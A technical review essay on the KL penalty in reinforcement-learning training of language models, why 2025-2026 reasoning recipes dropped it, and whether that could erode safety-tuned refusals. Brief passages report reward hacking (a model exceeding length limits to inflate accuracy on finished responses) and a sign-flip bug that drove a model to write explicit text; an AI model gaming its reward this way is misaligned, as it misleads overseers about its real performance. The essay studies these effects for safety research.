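# Removing the KL penalty from reasoning reinforcement learning, and what it does to safety training

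## What the KL penalty is and what a reference model preserves

The KL penalty is a term in a language model's training objective that keeps the model close to a frozen earlier copy of itself, called the reference model. The reference model is usually the checkpoint where training began. The penalty spread with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. In 2025 several teams published recipes that omit the penalty when training models to reason through mathematics and code, and others copied them. Models that go through such training have often already learned to refuse dangerous requests. The penalty might help preserve that behaviour by discouraging change, while a reward for correct mathematics does nothing to maintain it.

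### Responses, samples and scores

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so for a prompt x the model defines a distribution π(y|x) over all possible responses y. The model answers a question by sampling one response from this distribution, which is why the same question can get different answers.

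Training changes the model's distribution in stages. Pretraining fits it to a very large body of text and produces the base model, which does little besides continue text. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) shows how two models respond to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base named George W. Bush and went on to the governor of Florida, a gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which had been through RLHF and other training after pretraining, gave a two-sentence answer and stopped. This later training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate curated answers to instructions, and continues with reinforcement learning.

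In reinforcement learning, the model samples several responses to a prompt, a scoring procedure gives each one a reward, and an update makes the high-scoring responses more probable and the low-scoring ones less so. In RLHF the reward comes from a second model. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) asked labellers to pick the best of four continuations of a passage, fitted a reward model to their choices, and trained the language model using the reward model's scores. A reward model like this approximates human judgement from a small sample of it, and it can go badly wrong on text unlike that sample.

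Verifiable-reward RL replaces the learned reward model with an automatic check. In Lambert's example, the task is to sum the primes below 20. A short program extracts the final answer from the response, and the reward is 1 if that answer is 77 and 0 otherwise. For code, the check is typically a set of unit tests.

### KL divergence

KL divergence measures how far one distribution, P, lies from another, Q:

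$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_y P(y)\,\ln\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

The KL divergence of P from Q is the average, over responses drawn from P, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each response is under P than under Q. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise.

Suppose a mathematics question has only two possible responses, and the reference model gives the wrong one a probability of 0.9 and the right one 0.1. After some training, the model gives each 0.5. The divergence of the trained model from the reference model, called the reverse KL, is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) = −0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51 nats. The forward KL, which averages over the reference model's responses instead, is 0.37 nats.

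Forward and reverse KL can differ greatly. Suppose training had removed the right answer, so that the model always gave the wrong one. The reverse KL would be only 0.11 nats, while the forward KL would be infinite. Reverse KL penalizes a model lightly for dropping responses, but heavily for starting to give responses that the reference model almost never gave. If the reference model had found the right answer one time in a thousand, and the trained model now found it half the time, the reverse KL would be 2.8 nats. RLHF uses reverse KL, which is also convenient because trainers can estimate it from the responses that the model has already sampled.

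### The penalised objective and its first uses

With the penalty in place, training maximises

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)}\,r(x,y)\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)\Big]$$

Here θ stands for the model's weights, r for the reward, x for a prompt from the training set D, and β for the weight on the penalty. In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) differentiate this objective and show that it amounts to giving each sampled response an adjusted score, r − β ln(π_θ/π_ref). If the model is now five times as likely as the reference model to give a response, the penalty lowers that response's score by about 1.6β. Implementations often spread the penalty over the tokens and add the reward once, at the end of the response (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*,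 2026).

Ziegler and colleagues show that the distribution that maximises the objective is the reference model's distribution with each response's probability multiplied by e^(r/β), where r is the response's reward, and then rescaled to sum to 1. In the two-response question, suppose the right answer has a reward of 1, the wrong answer has a reward of 0, and the reference model gives the right answer 10% of the time. The best distribution gives the right answer 23% of the time at β = 1, 45% at β = 0.5, and more than 99.9% at β = 0.1. A small β therefore still permits a very large change where the reward favours it. At any β above zero, the penalty resists changes that the reward does not favour, so two responses with equal rewards keep, at the optimum, the same odds relative to each other that they had in the reference model. This property makes the penalty interesting for safety.

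An early use of the KL penalty was to keep generated text coherent. Ziegler and colleagues trained a model to continue book passages in a cheerful style, and because labellers judged only the style, coherence had to come from the penalty. When the researchers removed the penalty and rewarded the model with a sentiment classifier, it produced strings like "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" Replacing the penalty with a bonus for randomness also produced gibberish. The penalty they did use still let the model move far from the reference model. For the cheerful style, they adjusted β during training to hold the divergence at 10 nats on continuations of about 24 tokens, which means a typical response became about 22,000 times more probable than it was under the reference model.

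The other motive was distrust of the reward model. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) trained several summarisers against one reward model, each with a different β, and had people compare their summaries with human-written ones. A little optimisation improved the summaries, but more made them worse, and at the far end the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), which compares human with AI-generated preferences, describes how a model trained without the KL term can drift towards unnatural, low-quality language that the reward model happens to score highly. Neither motive concerned refusing harmful requests.

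### GRPO and its two limits on change

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is the algorithm most associated with verifiable-reward RL, although *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced it, still used a learned reward model. Its objective is an average of scores, one for each token that the model samples. The score of a token is

$$\min\big[\rho\hat A,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}[\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}]$$

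The model samples a group of responses to the same question (64 in the *DeepSeekMath* run). Training averages the scores over the tokens of each response and then over the responses in the group.

The advantage Â measures how good a response was compared with the rest of its group. It is the response's reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one response in four is correct, with rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the correct one gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. A group whose responses are all correct or all wrong contributes no signal.

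The ratio ρ is the probability that the current model gives a token, divided by the probability that the last snapshot gave it. The snapshot is the copy of the model that produced the samples. Multiplying ρ by the advantage rewards the model for making the tokens of good responses more likely and those of bad responses less likely. Clipping removes this incentive once the probability has changed enough. With ε = 0.2, for example, there is no further reward for raising a good token's probability above 1.2 times its snapshot value, or for lowering a bad token's below 0.8 times.

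The last term is the KL penalty, which *DeepSeekMath* weights by β = 0.04 and estimates from the probabilities of the sampled tokens. Earlier RLHF mostly used proximal policy optimization (PPO), GRPO's parent algorithm, and subtracted the penalty from the reward. GRPO puts it in the loss instead, which keeps the advantage simple. Zang objects to this in a blog note, arguing that because the samples come from the snapshot and not from the model being trained, a KL term in the loss should cover the whole vocabulary rather than only the sampled tokens.

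Clipping and the KL penalty both restrain change, but they measure it from different starting points. Clipping compares the model with a recent snapshot of itself, which GRPO refreshes at every training step. The KL penalty compares it with a reference model that stays fixed for much longer. If a token starts with a probability of 0.01 and that probability rises by a factor of 1.2 at each of 20 steps, every step respects the clip, and none moves the token's distribution by more than about 0.01 nats from the previous snapshot. But the final probability is 0.38, and the reverse KL from the starting point is about 1.1 nats. Only the KL penalty measures this total change. In the *DeepSeekMath* procedure, the reference model stays fixed for a whole round of training, until the reward model is due for an update.

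Another reason not to rely on clipping is that it had no effect in the *DeepSeekMath* run, which made a single update after each batch of samples. At the time of that update, the current model and the snapshot are identical, so every ratio is exactly 1. Anything that kept the model close to its starting point therefore came from the KL penalty and small steps.

### What staying close preserves

A penalty for moving away from the reference model preserves whatever the reference model does, good or bad. Lambert writes that the reference is most often the instruction-tuned model but can also be an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning. Some reasoning recipes start reinforcement learning from a base model, without fine-tuning it first.

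For safety, the important distinction is between a base model and a safety-tuned model, which has already learned to refuse harmful requests. Researchers usually measure the loss of refusals by giving the model a set of harmful requests and reporting the unsafe rate, the share of its responses that a judge labels as harmful help. The judge is typically another language model or a classifier that reads both the request and the response.

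Suppose a safety-tuned model refuses a certain harmful request 99.9% of the time. If it is the reference model, a trained model that refuses only half the time has a KL divergence of 2.8 nats from it, and the penalty discourages that change. Now suppose the reference is a base model that refuses the same request 10% of the time. A trained model that also refuses 10% of the time has zero divergence and no penalty, while one that learned to refuse 90% of the time has a divergence of 1.8 nats. Because the base model has had no safety training, staying near it preserves none, and the penalty even works mildly against acquiring any.

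An accident at OpenAI shows that a model can stay fluent while behaving badly. Ziegler and colleagues describe a bug that flipped the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty, so training still pulled the model towards natural language while optimising for the lowest score. Because labellers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, the model learned to write only that, fluently, however innocent the opening. The reference model was a pretrained model without safety tuning.

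Even with a safety-tuned reference model, we can so far say only that the penalty may preserve refusals. The objective averages over training prompts, which in a mathematics run are mathematics questions, so the penalty does not measure how the model answers a request for help with a weapon. Any protection has to be indirect, through weights that affect responses to both kinds of prompt. There is some evidence that divergence on one kind of prompt can indicate changes on another. Lambert reports that Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2026) measured the KL divergence between trained and initial models only on the new task's prompts and found that it closely tracked the loss of performance on earlier tasks (R² = 0.96). They also found that reinforcement learning tends to stay closer to its starting point than supervised fine-tuning does, because the model learns only from responses it already gives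 with some probability. That would make the penalty partly redundant. However, they measured performance on earlier tasks, and a model can stop refusing harmful requests without getting worse at those tasks.

Recent training recipes increasingly omit the KL penalty. *AgentMath* (2025) drops it to help exploration, following DAPO, which along with Open-Reasoner-Zero helped make the omission accepted. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which uses a rule-based verifier for rewards, mentions the omission only in passing. At β = 0, the objective no longer refers to the starting model, as Dymetman (2026) points out in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*. With right-or-wrong rewards, a model that always repeats a single correct answer then scores exactly as well as one that keeps the full variety it began with. The objective also doesn't depend on whether the model still refuses what it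 used to refuse. What, if anything, does a safety-tuned model lose when its developers set β to 0?

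## Why reasoning recipes dropped the penalty

The teams that set β to 0 in 2025 were trying to reproduce DeepSeek's R1-Zero results and were not considering refusals. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had described R1-Zero in January of that year, a model it made by running verifiable-reward RL directly on a base model. During training, the model's responses grew longer and its mathematics scores rose. DeepSeek left out many training details, so other groups developed their own recipes and released the code. Many of these recipes had no KL penalty.

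### The argument in DAPO

*DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a recipe that researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University used to train Qwen2.5-32B, a base model from Alibaba, on about 17,000 mathematics problems with whole-number answers. The reward was +1 for a matching answer and −1 for anything else.

They argue against the KL penalty in four sentences. RLHF, they write, aims to align a model's behaviour without letting it move too far from the initial model. But a model learning to reason through long chains of thought (the working it writes out before its answer) can end up far from the initial model. They conclude that the restriction is unnecessary and leave the term out.

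If good reasoning lies far from the starting model, the penalty gets in the way. That is a fair reason to weaken or drop it, but it doesn't show that the starting model had nothing worth keeping. Yu and colleagues could ignore that question because they started from a base model and wanted only to improve its mathematics.

They also did not test the change by itself. Their benchmark was the 2024 AIME, 30 problems from an American school mathematics contest, with scores averaged over 32 attempts. Plain GRPO reached 30%. They then added techniques one at a time, each on top of the last:

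| Step | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30% |
| Ignore responses that ran past the length limit | 36% |
| Raise the upper clipping limit, so that unlikely tokens can gain probability faster | 38% |
| Deduct reward gradually as a response nears the length limit | 41% |
| Weight every token equally, instead of every response | 42% |
| Replace questions that the model always or never gets right | 50% |

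None of these steps consists of removing the KL penalty. The paper includes the KL term in GRPO's objective but gives no β for the GRPO baseline, so a reader can't tell whether the baseline had a penalty. Either the penalty was removed as part of one of these steps, or all six scores come from training without one, so we can't infer the penalty's effect from the 20-point gain.

### The comparison in Open-Reasoner-Zero

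Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did run a comparison in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*. Their recipe is simpler than DAPO. It uses ordinary PPO with a reward of 1 for a matching answer and 0 otherwise, and has neither a KL penalty nor a bonus for randomness. Unlike GRPO, PPO trains a second network, the critic, which predicts the reward that a partly written response will earn. The advantage measures how much better the response turned out than the critic predicted. At each step the model wrote 64 responses to each of 128 questions and was then updated once.

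Starting from the Qwen2.5-32B base model, this recipe scored 48.1% on AIME 2024, 92.2% on MATH500 (500 competition problems) and 55.5% on GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions). DeepSeek's run from the same base model scored 47.0%, 91.6% and 55.0%, and took ten times as many training steps. Hu and colleagues present dropping the penalty as a departure from standard RLHF and from earlier reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot.

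The comparison used the 7B model. Hu and colleagues trained it with the penalty in the reward, with the penalty in the loss, and with no penalty. A penalty in the reward directly lowers the training reward, so comparing the runs on training reward would be unfair. They instead compared response length and average accuracy on MATH500, AIME 2024 and GPQA Diamond.

Training with neither form of penalty gave the best average accuracy and the most growth in response length. Hu and colleagues published this result as training curves without a table of final scores, so the size of the gap is unclear. For scale, the 7B model they released, trained without a penalty, averages 45% across the three benchmarks. They also report that both forms of the penalty slowed training and used extra computation, and that dropping them left fewer settings to tune.

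An appendix reports a similar experiment on a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 Instruct that had been further fine-tuned on worked reasoning examples. Training without a KL loss again gave the best stability and final performance. The authors also mention early experiments in which a KL penalty in the reward significantly affected the model's reasoning ability. These results come from small models and cover only the penalty strengths that the team tried. The NeurIPS 2025 version reports that the recipe carries over to other model families and training domains without changes to the algorithm.

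### The cost of a second model

To compute the KL term, a trainer has to keep a full copy of the reference model in memory and run every sampled response through it. For a model with 32 billion weights stored at two bytes each, the copy takes 64 GB. The copy only scores tokens and doesn't generate text or get updated, so training with the KL term needs well under twice the resources.

Rastogi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Magistral*, the report on the French company Mistral's first reasoning models, give this extra computation as a reason for removing the penalty. They acknowledge that the penalty helps to maintain alignment with the initial model, but say that under GRPO the model diverges substantially anyway, so the computation isn't justified. On its own this is a weak reason, since RLHF teams had accepted the extra computation for years, and it becomes a good one only if the penalty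 achieves nothing.

### Room to explore and longer responses

The most informative test by a recipe's own developers is in the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (He et al., 2025). He and colleagues started with a 7B model that DeepSeek had already trained to imitate R1's reasoning, and they raised the limit on response length from one training stage to the next. The first stage used β = 0.001. They then ran the second stage twice from the resulting checkpoint, once with β = 0.001 and once with β = 0. With the penalty on, the KL divergence from the original model fell rapidly towards zero, and accuracy on AIME 2024 stopped improving. They used β = 0 in every stage for the models they released.

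*Magistral* reports that Mistral's team dropped the penalty because the model diverged from its reference even with it, while Skywork's team dropped it because it stopped the model from diverging. Both can be true, because the same penalty coefficient β can be weak in one setup and strong in another.

One reason is that reasoning responses are long, and the KL divergence of a response adds up over its tokens. Suppose a model differs from its reference by an average of 0.1 nats per token, β is 0.001, and a correct answer earns a reward of 1. A 300-token chat answer then has a KL divergence of 30 nats and a penalty of 0.03. A 10,000-token reasoning response has a KL divergence of 1,000 nats and a penalty of 1, which cancels the reward. The easiest ways to reduce the penalty are to write less or to write like the reference model. This would explain why Hu and colleagues saw the penalty hold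 back response length.

The second reason is that groups whose responses are all right or all wrong give GRPO no signal, but the KL term still applies to them. He et al. point out that these groups raise the penalty's share of the update, and filter them out of training.

The usual way of estimating the KL term may also be at fault. *iGRPO* (2026), a recipe that keeps the penalty, works out the push that this estimate gives to each sampled token:

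$$\beta\left(\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}-1\right)$$

A positive value raises the token's probability and a negative one lowers it. If the trained model now gives a token ten times as much probability as the reference model did, the value is −0.9β, and it can never go below −β. It has no upper limit. If a token's probability has dropped from 0.5 to 0.001, the value is +499β on the rare occasions when the model samples it. With β = 0.001 that is about 0.5, roughly the size of an ordinary advantage, and it raises the probability of a token that training had discouraged.

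*DeepSeek-V3.2* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) identifies this as a source of noisy updates that build up and destabilise training. Its correction multiplies the estimate by the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability under the snapshot that generated it. At the first update after sampling, the push becomes β ln(π_ref/π_θ), which is +6.2β for the same token. Skywork's comparison used the uncorrected estimate, so some of the harm it found may have come from the estimate rather than from staying close to a reference.

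Even with the correction, DeepSeek's researchers found that the best penalty strength varies between domains, and that in some, such as mathematics, a weak penalty or none at all can improve performance. This claim is more limited than the one in *DAPO*, and the team could apply a different β to each kind of task.

Two recipes from 2026 complicate the claim that the penalty prevents exploration. *AGPO* (2026), from a search advertising group at the Chinese retailer JD, compared three values of β on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. On the AIME 2024 problems, the model got 30.1% right on a single attempt with β = 0, 29.2% with 0.0005 and 28.5% with 0.001. The order was the same on four other mathematics benchmarks, with gaps of 0.9 to 1.4 points between β = 0 and β = 0.001. These differences are small, and they almost disappeared when the model had 256 attempts at each question. With β = 0, performance also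 fell noticeably after several hundred updates.

*ReToolSQL* (2026) trains models to turn questions into database queries. When Google's Gemma 4 E4B was trained with no penalty, its entropy, a measure of how varied its token choices are, fell from about 0.40 to 0.10 within 40 steps and stayed there. Accuracy then levelled off. In a second run, the penalty weight β was 0.005 for the first 40 steps, 0.001 for the next 40 and 0 after that. Entropy fell more slowly, and accuracy kept improving well past the point where it had levelled off in the first run.

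The penalty can preserve exploration as well as restrict it. Early in training, the reference model's answers are usually more varied than those the reward favors, so staying near it stops the model from settling too soon on one way of answering. Later, the penalty may hold the model back from useful answers that the reference model almost never gives. *Magistral* considered the KL penalty as a way to maintain variety, but found that it mostly hindered training and instead adjusted the upper clipping limit by hand.

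### A reward that a program can check

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) give a more principled reason in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. They set β to 0 throughout their work on Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that removes two biases in how it weights responses and questions. They argue that in RLHF the penalty keeps the model to the kinds of response that the reward model scores accurately. A rule-based checker's accuracy isn't limited to certain kinds of response, so a program that looks for the answer 77 gives the same result however unusual the working is. Dropping the penalty also saves memory and computation. They cite Hu and colleagues for the possibility that it improves results, but did not run their own comparison.

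Using a checker deals well with one of RLHF's two motives for the penalty, distrust of a learned reward model. It doesn't help keep the text coherent, which was the other motive, because the checker reads only the final answer. Mistral's team reports that reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, without any countermeasure, often produces responses in mixed languages. In preliminary experiments, they frequently saw English, Chinese and Russian words together. They fixed this by adding 0.1 to the reward when a classifier found that the problem, the reasoning and the answer were all in the same language.

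A checkable reward can also go wrong through the rules around it, even when the answer check works. In one experiment, He and colleagues stopped counting responses that ran past the length limit, so that the model would not lose reward for unfinished work. The model then exceeded the limit more often, and its accuracy on finished responses rose while its overall accuracy fell, which they describe as apparently a form of reward hacking. Hu and colleagues preferred the simplest possible reward because they found that complicated ones could leave room for exploitation.

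The mixed-language problem is the closest parallel in these reports to what could happen to refusals. A behaviour that the reward did not cover changed during training, and developers restored it by rewarding it directly. Anyone reading a few responses would notice three languages in one paragraph, but they would notice a lost refusal only by sending the model harmful requests, which a run on mathematics and code doesn't contain.

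### From base models to tuned ones

None of the reasons above concerns safety. That omission was reasonable for DAPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero, because both started from base models, which had no safety tuning to lose.

Some base models already behave a little like tuned ones. Liu and colleagues gave base models 500 mathematics questions without chat formatting. The Qwen2.5 models treated every one as a question to answer, while DeepSeek-V3-Base mostly continued the text. Liu and colleagues suspect that Alibaba included question-and-answer text in Qwen2.5's pretraining data. A base model trained on such text might also have learned some refusals, though their experiments did not test for this.

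When people copy a recipe for its mathematics scores, the information about its starting point does not come with it. The table lists the recipes by where their reinforcement learning began.

| Recipe | Starting model | β |
|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Base model | 0 |
| Hu and colleagues, main models | Base model | 0 |
| Liu and colleagues | Base model | 0 |
| He and colleagues | Model trained to imitate R1 | 0 |
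| Hu and colleagues, appendix | Llama 3.1 Instruct after more fine-tuning | 0 did best |
| Rastogi and colleagues | Mistral Medium 3 Instruct | 0 |
| DeepSeek-AI | Model fine-tuned on specialist models' output | Varies by domain, weak or 0 for mathematics |

Magistral is the clearest case of a laboratory setting β = 0 when training an instruction-tuned model that it meant to release. It cites DAPO, Open-Reasoner-Zero and Dr. GRPO as the work it built on, and all three used base models. ProRL, which kept a KL penalty, later objected that the argument for removing it often applies to base models but not to models that have already been fine-tuned.

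Mistral checked whether reinforcement learning had damaged other abilities. While AIME 2024 accuracy rose from 26.8% to 73.6%, the score on an internal test of function calling, in which the model operates outside software, went from 87.2 to 87.4, and the score for following instructions went from 86.8 to 87.4. Performance on questions about images held up or improved, even though the training used only text. This is good evidence that a model can improve greatly at mathematics without losing unrelated skills, and it counts against the idea that unpenalised training wears away everything it doesn't reward. However, the report gives no results for refusals, which may not behave like function calling and instruction following because they involve declining to do what the user wants. Mistral Medium 3 Instruct presumably had some training in refusing, but Mistral doesn't say how much.

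The Llama experiment in Open-Reasoner-Zero's appendix has the same limitation. Meta had given Llama 3.1 Instruct safety training, so the model had refusal behavior that further training could weaken, but Hu and colleagues focused on training stability, reward and response length. Fine-tuning on reasoning examples before reinforcement learning might also have changed the model's refusals, and comparing KL settings afterwards would not show that.

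DeepSeek instead trained DeepSeek-V3.2 on reasoning, tool use and human alignment in a single reinforcement learning stage, which it says avoids the forgetting that often occurs when one kind of training follows another. For general requests, the reward comes from a model that grades each response against criteria written for that prompt. In a setup like this, the alignment data can maintain behaviour that a mathematics reward doesn't measure, so a weak penalty on mathematics carries less risk than it would in a run on mathematics alone. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, an experimental version whose reinforcement learning used only reasoning data, would not have had this protection.

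### How common the setting is

Leaving out the KL penalty was common by the middle of 2025 but not universal. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to replicate DeepSeek's results, lists two more recipes that omitted it, SRPO and Xiaomi's MiMo, and two that kept it and still reported substantial improvements, Light-R1 and Logic-RL. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), which trained a range of base models, also kept the penalty. *iGRPO* kept it in 2026 and raised a 14B mathematics model's average over six benchmarks from 75.4% to 78.2%. These results show that reasoning can improve with the penalty in place, but not that the penalty helped, since the recipes differ in many other ways.

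The number of recipes at β = 0 makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because some teams cite earlier work instead of publishing their own comparisons. Liu and colleagues cite Hu and colleagues on performance, and Mistral's team cite DAPO, which reports no comparison. Among the 2025 recipes described here, the only published comparisons are Open-Reasoner-Zero's training curves and Skywork's second-stage experiment, both on small models.

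By 2026, some recipes no longer explained why they dropped the penalty. *DeepTool* (2026), which trains models to use tools while they reason, includes a KL term in its loss but sets the coefficient to 0.0. It says that clipping prevents excessive deviation from the reference policy. Clipping can't do this over a whole run, because it only limits change relative to a snapshot that is updated as the model trains. Someone who copied these settings onto a safety-tuned model could wrongly believe that training was still constrained to keep it close to the original.

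Closed laboratories mostly do not publish β, so outsiders cannot tell how common β = 0 is among the most widely used models. Yu and colleagues complain that OpenAI and DeepSeek concealed key technical details in the o1 announcement and the R1 report. Researchers studying how removing the penalty affects refusals therefore have to use models with documented training, such as OLMo 3, or train their own.

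## Training runs compared with and without the penalty

A clean test of the KL penalty needs at least two training runs that start from the same model, use the same data and differ only in β. Open-Reasoner-Zero and Skywork ran tests like this, but judged them mostly by scores on mathematics and science. Later experiments also looked at the effects of training for too long, and at abilities that the training did not cover. None of these experiments counted harmful responses, so they provide only indirect evidence about refusals.

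### Faster learning, lower general scores

Hong, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *APO*, asked whether removing the penalty had unintended consequences. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct, a small instruction-tuned model from Alibaba that accepts images and text, on 20,000 questions, many about diagrams, charts and geometry figures. They did two runs using GRPO with eight responses per question, one with the KL penalty and one without it.

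The table shows percent accuracy on MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning about images, and MathVerse, a test of math problems with diagrams. It also includes four of MathVista's sub-scores.

| | Starting model | β = 0 | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista, overall | 57.8 | 64.1 | 60.5 |
| Statistical reasoning | 73.8 | 78.1 | 69.4 |
| Arithmetic reasoning | 51.0 | 61.8 | 61.7 |
| Textbook questions | 60.1 | 58.9 | 58.2 |
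| Visual questions | 47.5 | 54.7 | 55.3 |
| MathVerse | 35.0 | 38.9 | 37.5 |

The unpenalised run also learned faster. But three of the four sub-scores differ by less than a point between the runs. The large gap is in statistical reasoning, where the penalised model ended up worse than the model it started from. The penalty is meant to keep the model close to its starting point, so it doesn't easily explain this drop, and part of the gap may be chance in a single pair of runs.

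The order changed as training continued. Without the penalty, accuracy on MathVista peaked and then declined, while the penalised run kept improving steadily. Hong and colleagues attribute the decline to forgetting as the model moved further from its reference. As support, they report that the penalised run consistently scored higher on MMStar and MMMU, two benchmarks that test broad understanding of images and text. This is the most direct evidence that removing the penalty makes a model lose abilities it already had. However, they published the comparison on these two benchmarks as a chart and did not report β, so we know the direction of the effect but not its size, or whether a weaker penalty would have preserved as much.

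They then tried to get both benefits by relaxing the penalty where it seemed to do the most harm. For a correct response, they multiplied β by

$$f(d)=1-e^{\,e(d-1)}$$

where d is the share of the group's responses that were wrong. If one response in eight is correct, its penalty falls to 29% of the usual strength, and if half are correct it falls to 74%. Wrong responses keep the full penalty. With this change, accuracy reached 66.1% on MathVista, higher than either of the first two runs. Their final model, which also penalised overlong wrong answers, scored 48.9% on MMMU and 61.3% on MMStar, against 47.6% and 54.1% for the starting model. So the choice between better reasoning and better general ability was partly a result of applying one β to every response.

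### What the penalty does when a run goes wrong

*ARMOR* (July 2026) examines the later stage of training, when an unpenalised run starts to get worse. Huang, Wu and colleagues, mostly from the University of Science and Technology of China, used the DAPO recipe to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model with extra pretraining on mathematical text. Accuracy on AIME 2024 peaked at 37.1% after 140 steps and then fell, while the training reward kept rising. The reward and the test checked answers in the same way, so the gap came from the model improving on its training questions in ways that did not carry over to new ones.

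The researchers resumed training from the step-140 checkpoint with different values of β. They also made that checkpoint the reference model, so the penalty held the model near its best version so far instead of pulling it back towards the weaker model it had started from. They had tried using the original base model as the reference, but report that performance deteriorated rapidly.

With β = 0, accuracy fell again as soon as training resumed. With β at 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1, it improved briefly before falling. Only β = 1 prevented the collapse, but it also prevented any further improvement. DeepSeek-R1 used 0.001. Huang and colleagues saw the same pattern with a second KL estimator whose gradients are unbiased, so a noisy estimator doesn't seem to be the cause here, though it might explain Skywork's earlier result.

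To explain the failure, they measured both directions of KL after 100 further steps. Raising β sharply reduced the reverse KL, which the penalty limits, but the forward KL fell much more slowly.

In an invented example of how this can happen, the reference model solves a problem by method A 89.9% of the time, by method B 10% of the time, and by a shortcut 0.1% of the time. After training with a weak penalty, the model uses the shortcut half the time and method B only 0.01% of the time. The reverse KL is 2.8 nats and the forward KL is 1.2. A stronger penalty pushes the shortcut back to 0.1%, but method B stays at 0.01% and method A takes up the rest. The reverse KL falls 96%, to 0.1 nats, while the forward KL falls only by half, to 0.6.

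The penalty acts through the responses that the model samples. The model samples the shortcut constantly, so the penalty lowers its probability, but it hardly ever samples method B, so the penalty does almost nothing to make that method more likely again. A model can therefore narrow to a few patterns that the reference model also used, with little increase in reverse KL, and lose the variety that helped it on unfamiliar questions.

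Huang and colleagues tested a remedy that adds one correct response from the reference model to each group of samples, which exposes the trained model to methods it might otherwise drop. Training remained stable where the penalty had failed. They combined this with an objective that treats the data as coming from a mixture of the trained and reference models, and they periodically replaced the reference. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 37.1% to 43.0% over 200 more steps. Scores rose from 38.3% to 42.5% on GPQA and from 43.9% to 46.0% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge in many subjects.

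This fits their explanation, although the added responses might have helped simply because they are extra correct examples. They chose the best checkpoints using the same 30 AIME problems they report scores on, which inflates every peak score. The remedy did not always protect general ability. With another training algorithm, the mathematics average rose by 1.7 points, but GPQA fell from 40.8% to 39.0% and MMLU-Pro from 43.3% to 42.2%. They suggest this happened because longer training increases the risk of forgetting and because that algorithm often discards the added responses.

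For a safety-tuned model, the choice of reference model for the penalty would matter a great deal. By step 140, the model had trained without any penalty. If it had lost some of its refusals by then, a penalty measured from that checkpoint would help keep it from regaining them. A penalty measured from the original model would protect refusals, but that kind of penalty quickly hurt performance in this experiment.

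### Stronger penalties in small models

In *PrAg-PO*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found a similar trade-off in smaller models, of 1.5 to 1.7 billion weights. They trained on about 8,500 competition problems and compared GRPO at β = 0.001 with the DAPO objective, which has no penalty. All three models averaged higher with DAPO over five mathematics benchmarks, by 1.5 points for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 1.6 for a small model that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1, and 5.2 for Qwen3-1.7B. DAPO also changes the clipping limits, so we can't attribute the whole difference to β. Runs without the penalty collapsed after roughly 400 to 1,500 steps.

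Lu and colleagues then trained with GRPO at β = 0.04, the value used in *DeepSeekMath*, for much longer. The collapse came later, but accuracy stayed substantially below that of their own method, which has no KL penalty. They argue that the strong penalty kept the model too close to the base model to explore. Their method varies the wording and required format of the prompts so the model can't specialise in one template. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B it kept improving for more than 2,000 steps, though they warn that it can still collapse eventually. A run can therefore remain stable for a long time without a KL penalty if something else keeps the model from specialising.

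Even a β of 0.04 hurt performance in their experiment, while Huang and colleagues saw brief gains at 0.1. The results may differ because the reference models did. Staying near an untrained base model means giving up most of what training could add, but less is lost when the reference is a checkpoint that already reasons well.

*Target Policy Optimization* (Kaddour, 2026) reports a much starker result from tiny transformers trained from scratch. In one task, the model had to copy a binary string in reverse order and earned a reward only if the whole copy was right. The table shows how often GRPO-trained models made a mistake.

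| String length | β = 0.04 | β = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 14.5% | 66.6% |
| 8 | 27.6% | 92.5% |
| 9 | 30.0% | above 95% |
| 10 | 50.4% | above 95% |

Without the penalty, the error rate rose during training instead of falling. But these models had no earlier abilities to preserve, and Kaddour measured the KL divergence from the snapshot that had produced the latest batch of samples, not from a fixed reference model. The penalty therefore limited how far the model moved on one batch, which is also the purpose of clipping. Clipping was active too, because each batch was used for several updates, but it did not keep training stable by itself. This is a reason to doubt the claim in *DeepTool* that clipping makes the KL term unnecessary. The result doesn't show whether a fixed reference protects older behaviour.

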